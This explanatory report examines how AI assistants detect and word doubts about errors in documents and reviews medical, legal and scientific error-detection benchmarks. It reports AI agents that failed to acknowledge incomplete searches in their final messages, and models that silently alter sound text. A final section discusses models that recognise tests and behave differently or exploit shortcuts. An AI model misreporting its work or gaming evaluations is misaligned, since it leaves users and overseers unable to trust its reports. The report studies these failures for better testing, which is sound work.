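A pharmacist who doubts a prescription normally holds it, calls the prescriber and records the answer. In *Prendergast v Sam & Dee*, an English case from the 1980s, a pharmacist dispensed without calling. He had misread a doctor's handwritten "Amoxil", an antibiotic, as "Daonil", a diabetes drug, and the patient suffered brain damage. The strength and number of daily doses on the prescription suited Amoxil but not Daonil, and the court held that this should have made the pharmacist suspicious. It held him 75% responsible and the doctor 25%. The doctor had written the right drug's name, though badly, so the main error was the pharmacist's misreading. A pharmacist in that position should ask which drug the doctor prescribed, because asking "Is the dose of Daonil correct?" means assuming he read the name correctly.

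Editors put "sic", Latin for "thus", in square brackets after an odd word in a quotation to show that it was in the original. An assistant can do the same in an exact transcript, but "sic" is a poor way to express a doubt because it implies an error without explaining it. A surgeon who read "right kidney [sic]" would know that somebody found the word odd, but not why. Some style guides let editors correct obvious typing errors in quotations from modern works without comment.

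If a copyeditor isn't sure that a passage is wrong, an author query works better. The copyeditor leaves the text alone and writes in the margin, for example, "The text has 1918 and the table has 1981. Which is correct?" As with the hospital query, the copyeditor points to both passages and leaves the choice to the author.

### What AI developers ask of their models

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) told them not to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. An assistant that noticed the conflict over the kidney and wrote "right" without comment would break this rule. Users can turn the rule off only by saying so explicitly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that defaults on truthfulness shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes".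 An assistant may therefore leave out typing errors if the user writes "don't mention typing errors", but not merely because the user sounds impatient.

The 2025 version also told models to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. Stating an assumption that the user can correct is often better than asking a trivial question. In one example, a user uploads a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The model should ask for the name on the label, and guessing that it looks like ibuprofen counts as a violation.

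In that version, OpenAI ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The order alone can't settle the kidney case. If left and right are equally likely, a hedged guess has an equal chance of being better or worse than no answer. The decision depends on how much better or worse, and the patient could lose a healthy kidney if the assistant names the wrong side, while a blank only means someone has to make a phone call. The ranking does count against needless hedging, because a hedged right answer ranks below a confident one.

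OpenAI published a revised and reorganised Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with an older version and found the two similar in philosophy and practice. A model should still disclose its assumption or ask when a matter is unclear, sensitive or costly, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). In OpenAI's example, an agent that automatically pays invoices asks before paying when the bank details have changed. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new honesty value also covers being truthful about the model's uncertainty.

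The new version also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI is writing about users' wishes, but an assistant that silently corrects a document makes much the same mistake when it decides privately what the author meant. The new version only sets targets. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

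Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has similar aims. It asks Claude to be calibrated, to volunteer information the user would want, and to point out when a course of action seems mistaken while respecting the decision of the person it works for. The hospital rules give more detail about how to word a doubt than either company's general principles do.

### Ignored warnings and accepted mistakes

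Doctors dismiss many of the warnings that hospital prescribing software gives them about allergies, interactions and doses. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. In 2014, Karen Nanji and colleagues reported that clinicians overrode 53% of 157,483 alerts in US outpatient care. Reviewers judged about half of a sample of those overrides to be appropriate.

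The average combines types of alert with very different results. Clinicians overrode about 77% of allergy warnings, and 92% of those overrides were appropriate, which suggests that most of the warnings were useless. They overrode 78% of warnings about patients' kidney function, but only 12% of those overrides were appropriate. Clinicians may have learned from useless warnings to dismiss useful ones, though these figures can't prove it.

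The number of warnings seems to matter too. In 2017, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder about the same patient visit.

Unlike a doctor who sees dozens of alerts a day, a patient who uploads one report will probably read a single clear warning, and may believe it too readily. Even experts can defer to machines, as radiologists did in a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues. The 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong.

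| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These radiologists had the images in front of them. Someone who reads only a corrected letter has less to check the correction against, so the effect could be stronger. However, the experiment tested ratings of images, not corrections to text.

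Wording can reduce this deference. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. Phrases like "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. People still accepted some of the wrong answers. An assistant should therefore express doubt in the first person, as in "I can't tell which from the report", but shouldn't rely on the phrase alone. It should also leave the side blank so that the user has no guess to defer to.

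### At the top, in a note or nowhere

Once a suspected error is likely and serious enough to raise, the assistant has to decide where to mention it. A useful rule of thumb from OpenAI in 2025 was to communicate uncertainty whenever it would or should influence what the user does.

The assistant should state a doubt at the top of its answer if the doubt could change the user's next step, especially if that step is hard to undo. Examples include a surgical document that seems to name the wrong kidney, a dose that looks ten times too high, and an invoice with new bank details. The user may stop reading after the first paragraph or copy the answer into an email, so they could miss a warning at the end. If the assistant writes a letter or form that other people will act on, it should state the doubt there too.

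A note beside the passage is enough if the doubt affects a detail but not the decision. For example, a summary of a patient's history might give the year of an old appendix operation as 2011, with a note that another page has 2012. If the operation has no bearing on the current treatment, the note can stay beside the date. But if the user needs the date for an insurance form, the assistant should move the note to the top of the summary.

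The assistant shouldn't mention an error that wouldn't mislead any reader, such as the header with "chest removal" for "chest tube removal". It also shouldn't mention odd passages that turned out to be intentional. Both rules change if the user asks for proofreading or an exact copy, because small errors are then part of the task.

If a long contract raises thirty doubts, the assistant can put the one or two most consequential at the top, say how many others there are, and list the rest separately. It should order them by possible harm rather than by page number. If the same wrong name appears twelve times, one flag is enough. The assistant should keep general disclaimers out of the list, because a reader who finds nothing useful in the first few items may stop reading.

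### When the user or the author insists

A user who disagrees about a suspected error may know something the assistant doesn't. If the patient replies that a second scan showed the mass on the right, the assistant should revise its view, but merely repeating that the impression is correct adds no evidence. In 2025, OpenAI told its models not to change their stance solely to agree with the user.

The assistant can restate the conflict once, rather than keep arguing, and then write the letter accurately, for example: "The impression gives the right kidney, and the patient confirms this side. The findings give the left." This lets the surgeon see where the claim comes from. If the user wants the sentence about the findings removed, the assistant has a good reason to object, because the surgeon would be relying on a letter that hides the conflict. Attaching the full radiology report would be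 a reasonable compromise.

An author's confirmation is good evidence that she meant what she wrote, but weaker evidence that what she wrote is true. AHIMA and ACDIS forbid staff to resend a query, to the same doctor or a different one, just to override an answer they didn't want. New clinical evidence can justify another query, and staff can also ask for the evidence behind a diagnosis that the record doesn't seem to support. If the radiologist replies "right" from memory, the user can reasonably ask whether she has looked at the images again.

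A person who insists that a contract's wording is correct may profit from that wording. The advertising company at 35 Wall Street maintained that "Lessee" was deliberate, but the court still changed it. An assistant that gets such a confirmation should record who gave it, and look for earlier drafts or the other party's view before treating the question as settled.

If a doctor confirms a dose that a pharmacist still believes is dangerous, the pharmacist can refuse to dispense the drug. An agent that enters doses should similarly be able to leave the doctor's order unchanged, hold the entry, and pass both its doubt and the doctor's answer to another qualified person.

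## How to test a model's judgement about errors

A developer needs to measure whether an assistant finds real errors, leaves correct text alone and words its doubts well. Existing tests cover parts of this, but most tell the model to look for errors, and in most at least half of the documents contain one. A good score therefore may not predict how well the model does in ordinary work.

### The main tests so far

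*MedErrBench* (2026) points out that most research on medical error detection depends on MEDEC, a set of 3,848 short clinical texts in English. About 87% of the texts come from medical exam questions and the rest from hospital notes. Annotators with clinical training put a single error into 54% of the texts. In one, they changed a correct diagnosis of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (thickened heart muscle) to aortic stenosis (a narrowed heart valve). A model has to decide whether a text contains an error and, if it does, find the sentence with the error and correct it.

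*A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues, November 2025) tested nine models on MEDEC. GPT-5 was the most accurate at deciding whether a text contained an error, at 74%. Two doctors who read part of the test set scored 80% and 72%. GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 28% of the error-free texts with a plain prompt, and 21% when the prompt included ten similar cases with their answers. The false alarms led to needless edits of correct sentences, including routine ones like "The patient was started on lisinopril."

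Ahmed and colleagues recommend GPT-5 for settings where missing an error is worse than a false alarm, because it found about 95% of the errors. But their published figures imply that it also flagged about half of the error-free texts.

MedErrBench is a newer alternative. It has 2,506 texts in English, Chinese and Arabic and covers ten kinds of error, according to *MedGuards* (2026).

The closest test for contracts is CLAUSE. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to alter US commercial contracts in ways such as removing terms, adding contradictions and misusing defined words, which produced over 7,500 altered contracts with about 24,000 alterations. Models then had to say whether a contract, altered or original, contained any discrepancy. On one of the two collections, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged over 90% of the altered contracts, but only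 about 48% of its flags were right. These figures imply that it flagged the originals about as often, so its answers were almost useless for telling altered contracts from originals.

*CLFEC* (Kai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models proofread long paragraphs of professional Chinese on current affairs, finance, law and medicine. Each paragraph has language errors, a factual error, both or neither. The best system, GLM-4.7 with a search tool, corrected 69% of the errors, and 63% of its corrections were right. Models were worst at finding errors in paragraphs that had both kinds. In one medical text, the diagnosis was a misspelt "urethritis", but the symptoms pointed to vaginitis. Models often fixed the spelling and kept the wrong diagnosis, which made it look more trustworthy.

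*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a benchmark of 83 scientific papers with 91 naturally occurring errors serious enough for a correction or retraction. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, found 21% of them, and 6% of the errors it reported were real.

Newer systems find far more errors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on the 29 mathematical errors in SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 with a single prompt. Google's tool, which divides a paper into parts and checks each in depth, found 26. The grading was more lenient than in the original study, so these scores aren't directly comparable with o3's. The paper also doesn't report how many false alarms the tool raised in this test. Jayaram and colleagues offered the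 tool to authors at two conferences, where 56% and 65% of respondents, respectively, found its feedback mostly or entirely factual.

None of these tests shows whether a model would notice an error without being asked to look. In *Mis-prompt*, Zeng, Feng and colleagues (2025) put mistakes into nearly 15,000 short questions without telling the models. One question states that Ortegal, a district in Spain, has three municipalities, names one and asks for the other two. Ortegal has four, but GPT-4o accepted the premise and gave two names, one of them wrong. The best of 13 models, Claude 3.5, averaged 51 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of errors a model finds with the share of its reported errors that are real.

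GPT-4o scored 73 for detecting factual errors in Mis-prompt but only 6.5 for language errors. The low score may not be a fault, because an assistant that understands a misspelt question should usually answer it without mentioning the spelling. Mis-prompt also tests mistakes in the user's own question, which averages 27 tokens (word fragments), so it can't measure how a model handles an error in a long document that somebody else wrote, such as a lease.

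### Why seeded errors mislead

Tests with seeded errors usually contain far too many of them. Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026), in *MExAS*, came closer to a realistic rate by combining some of MEDEC's texts with similar ones, so that only 4% of 4,676 texts contained an error. They asked AI agents to find all the errors. Claude Opus 5.5 divided the reading among smaller models, and in one run it told them to expect errors in about 50% of the texts, when the real figure was 3.8%. That run found 96.7% of the errors, but only 50.6% of its flags were correct.

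The model found about 87 of 90 errors and wrongly flagged about 85 sound texts, out of roughly 2,250. If half of the texts had contained an error, about 96% of the flags from a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would have been correct. A developer who saw only that result would expect one false alarm in 25 flags, but about half of the flags users received would be false alarms.

A test set in which many texts contain errors also rewards a model for flagging everything. If half of the texts contain an error, flagging every text gives an F1 of 67, because it finds all the errors and is right half the time. No model scored above 67 on the CLAUSE collection where Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged nearly everything. On MEDEC's exam texts, Zhang and Beheshti found that the three models with the highest F1 were the three worst at judging both notes in a matched pair correctly. One of them,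 Gemma 3-4B, flagged 94% of the faulty notes and 93% of the sound ones across all their test sets.

The CLFEC test set has about 49 errors per 10,000 characters. When Kai and colleagues ran three commercial proofreading programs on published professional texts, mostly from government websites, they could confirm an average of only four errors per 10,000 characters. The real gap is smaller, since the programs miss errors and the count for published texts left out punctuation. It still matters because the models' corrections became less reliable as the test paragraphs contained fewer errors, and models often edited error-free paragraphs to make them "more formal" or "more standard". With one search method, DeepSeek-V3.2 made more edits per 100 characters to error-free paragraphs than to those with both kinds of error.

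Seeded errors can also be too obvious. CLAUSE used a model to discard any alteration that wasn't a strong contradiction, which probably removed many of the subtle ones. Natural errors in finished documents tend to be harder to see, because authors and editors tend to remove the obvious ones.

The errors in CLFEC look fairly realistic on their own. Two raters each judged 71.5% of a sample to be natural, compared with 89.5% and 79.5% of a sample of real errors. But artificial errors can differ from real ones in how they fit the rest of the document. If a researcher changes one "left" to "right" in a sound report, every other mention of the side contradicts it. A doctor who believes that the mass is on the right will write "right" throughout and may plan the operation to match, so the text contains no contradiction. A clause pasted from an old contract may bring a different typeface or an outdated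 address with it, which a researcher who alters one word won't reproduce.

MEDEC is also limited as a test of whether a model can work out what an author meant to write. Many of its errors are wrong answers to exam questions, and a doctor who writes the wrong diagnosis nearly always meant to write it. Finding such an error takes medical knowledge, but the model doesn't have to infer what the author intended to write instead.

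Whether the errors are seeded or natural can make a large difference to the results. In Weng and colleagues' tests on X-ray reports, the share of flags that were correct fell from 98% on seeded errors to 22% on natural ones. But seeded errors remain useful for comparing two texts that differ in only one respect, and natural errors are hard to collect. For SPOT, about 27,000 comments on possible errors remained after a first automatic filter, but only 83 papers made it into the final set.

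### What counts as the right answer

Researchers who insert an error into a document know the original wording, but they don't know that the rest of the document is sound. CLAUSE treats every original contract as free of discrepancies, so a model that finds a real drafting mistake in one of them is marked as raising a false alarm.

Experts don't always judge finished documents reliably. When two doctors read the same MEDEC texts, they agreed on whether a text contained an error only 69% of the time. A larger panel might give a steadier verdict, but it still couldn't determine which side the radiologist meant in the kidney report. Establishing that requires asking the radiologist or checking an independent record, such as the dictation.

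Son and colleagues met this standard by including only errors that the papers' authors had admitted. Somebody had to notice and report each error first, so the list favours errors that people can find. They also scored any flag that was not on this list as a false alarm. Their case studies suggested that few of these flags were correct. However, *To Err Is Human* found mistakes in nearly all the AI papers it checked, though many were probably less serious. More of o3's flags may therefore have been correct than its 6% score suggests.

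The same problem arises with contradictions inside a large collection. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) looks for contradictions between articles, and notes that an editor has to consult the original sources to fix them. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025) contains 384 naturally occurring inconsistencies from 353 machine-learning papers. In one of its tasks, a model picks the right description of an inconsistency from four options, so it never has to decide whether there is one.

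CLFEC prefers the smallest repair when several would work. This makes grading easier, but it isn't evidence of what the author meant. In the kidney report, the smallest repair is to change "right" to "left", because that takes one edit and the reverse takes two. But the radiologist may have copied one "left" from the other, so both could be wrong.

Occasionally a tester can find the correct answer in the document itself. The Mis-prompt paper gives the size of its data set as 14,696 in one place and 14,969 in two others. The 14 categories in its own table add up to 14,696, so 14,969 is almost certainly a mistake.

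Researchers also need to check that the model receives the evidence. Alam (2026), in *What the Window Does Not Contain*, audited his own test, which asks questions about excerpts from company filings. For 36 of the 470 questions, the excerpt either lacked the evidence or contained numbers from which the answer had to be calculated. For example, a model that flags the word "month" in a contract as odd has not made an error of judgement if the researchers cut the page that defines it.

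### A better test

A better test would use documents that can be checked against an independent record, such as medical notes with the original dictation, minutes with an audio recording, and contracts with their drafts and later agreed amendments. Researchers would compare each document with its record and label it as sound, as having an error with a known correction, or as having a conflict that nobody could resolve from the document alone. The kidney report belongs in the last group, where a model should lose marks for a confident correction even if it happens to be right.

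Some of the documents should form matched pairs, in which the same odd passage is correct in one text and wrong in the other. For example, two leases could each set the rent at £1 a year. The first lease's other clauses show that this is a token rent between relatives, while the second lease's payment schedule lists quarterly instalments of £3,000. A model gets credit only if it flags the second lease and not the first. Zhang and Beheshti found that GPT-5 mini succeeded on 42% of the MEDEC pairs, where random guessing would succeed on 25%.

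The test also needs true statements about events after the model's training, such as a new tax rate, each paired with a corrupted version. Outdated knowledge was one of the most common problems authors reported with Google's paper-checking tool before its developers improved its search. Researchers should run these items with and without a search tool, and replace them for each new generation of models.

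The instructions should ask for a summary, a referral letter or a rent calculation, as a real user would. They should mention errors only in a separate run that measures the effect of asking the model to look for them.

Most documents in the test should contain no error. If the real error rate is 2%, a test with 1,000 documents has only 20 errors, too few for a precise result. It is more efficient to measure sensitivity on several hundred natural errors and specificity on several thousand sound documents, then calculate the positive predictive value for whatever base rate applies. The model should see the documents one at a time, because a batch full of errors may make it more likely to infer further errors, as it did with Gibson's readers.

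If the test involves a whole folder, researchers should record which documents the agent opened, because failing to open a document calls for a different remedy from reading it and misjudging the error. The OpenAI agents in the MExAS study often searched with keyword rules instead of reading everything. In 184 of 200 runs, they did not acknowledge in their final message that the search was incomplete.

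Each document also needs several runs. In SPOT, models rarely found the same errors across eight runs, so a single run can make a model look better or worse than it is.

### Six separate scores

A single score can hide serious faults, so the test should report six.

| Score | What it measures | Good result on the kidney report |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Whether the model flags documents with errors and leaves sound ones alone | A flag |
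| Location | Whether it quotes the right passage | Both "left kidney" and "right kidney", with their sections |
| Reconstruction | Whether it gives the author's meaning, or leaves it open if the page can't settle it | No choice of side |
| Calibration | Whether its stated probabilities match how often it is right | Near certainty of a problem, and no strong preference for either side |
| Wording | Whether a user can act on the message | A user who knows to call the radiology department |
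| Silent changes | Whether its work differs from the source without notice | A letter that quotes both passages |

Suppose a model writes "left kidney" in the referral letter without comment. A detection score counts this as a missed error, the same as if the model had copied "right" without noticing the conflict. A reconstruction score might count it as a success if the radiologist did mean "left". Only the score for silent changes shows that the model altered a medical document without telling anyone. A program can do much of this check by comparing the names, numbers, dates and sides in the model's work with those in the source.

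The answer key for reconstruction should accept any valid correction. Kai and colleagues accept only one correction for each error, and acknowledge that this penalises other valid ones. The two corrections to the solar farm formula should both get full marks because they always produce the same rent.

Researchers can score the wording of the model's message by showing it to people who haven't seen the document and asking them what is in doubt and whom they would contact. A model can grade the simpler cases if people check a sample. In Mis-prompt, GPT-4o's grades differed from human grades by 5.6% on average, though GPT-4o had also written most of the test.

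### Comparing two models

Suppose two models each read the same 1,000 documents, 20 of which contain an error. Model A raises 100 flags and 16 are right. Model B raises 25 and 12 are right. The table adds two simple policies for comparison.

| | Errors caught | False alarms | Documents judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | 98.0% |
| Model B | 12 | 13 | 97.9% |
| Model A | 16 | 84 | 91.2% |
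| Flag everything | 20 | 980 | 2.0% |

Accuracy doesn't help here because a program that never flags anything scores higher than both models. F1 is 53 for B and 27 for A, but these scores would be the same whether the errors were misspelt headings or references to the wrong kidney.

The better method is to compare the extra errors caught with the extra false alarms. A catches four more errors than B and raises 71 more false alarms, so A is better only if catching an error is worth more than avoiding 17.75 false alarms (71 ÷ 4). If each false alarm takes a minute of a radiologist's time, at the $4.74 a minute that Kim and colleagues used, catching an error has to be worth more than about $84. That is easy to justify for an error that could lead to the wrong operation, but not for a misnumbered heading.

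The same calculation shows when neither model is the best choice. B is better than flagging nothing if a catch is worth more than about 1.1 false alarms. Flagging everything, so that a person checks every document, is better than A only if a catch is worth more than 224 false alarms.

Silent changes can shift the result. Suppose B also silently altered two sound documents, and each change did as much harm as catching an error does good. The break-even point between A and B would then fall from 17.75 to about 11.8 false alarms.

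A's four extra catches could also be luck. With only 20 errors in the test, A's true detection rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. If A had caught 14 errors and B 13, with the same false alarms, the break-even point would be 71 instead of 17.75. Anyone choosing between the two models should first test them on more errors.

### Models that recognise or exploit the test

A model may recognise that it is taking a test and behave differently than it would with a real user. Claude Opus 5.5's guess that half of the clinical texts contained errors is consistent with this, since that rate is typical of tests but far too high for a hospital. The guess could also have been careless.

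A test's answers may also be in the model's training data. MEDEC is public, and Zhang and Beheshti could not rule out that the models they tested had been trained on it. SPOT uses only papers from 2024 onwards, which protected it from memorisation when it appeared in 2025, but a later model could have been trained on the retraction notices.

Realistic tasks, ordinary documents and a private answer key make it harder for a model to recognise a test, but no design can guarantee that it won't. The most useful check is to compare the test with real use. If a model flags 8% of the sound leases in the test but only 2% of similar leases that users upload, the test doesn't predict its behaviour, whatever the reason. Whoever makes the comparison would need the users' permission to examine their leases and would have to check a sample by hand.

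A model that flags everything will score poorly on a test that uses matched pairs and a large majority of sound documents, so training models to do well on the test would not reward flagging everything. A model that flags nothing will also score poorly, provided nobody relies on accuracy as the measure.

Models can learn subtler shortcuts. In Mis-prompt, training on similar examples raised one model's average score from 43 to 90. But all the questions with errors came from Mis-prompt, and the correct ones came from TriviaQA, an older set of quiz questions. The model may have partly learned to distinguish the two collections by style. Sound and faulty documents should therefore come from the same source and go through the same processing. Researchers should also leave some kinds of error out of any training data they release, and compare the model's results on those kinds with its results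 on the kinds included in training.
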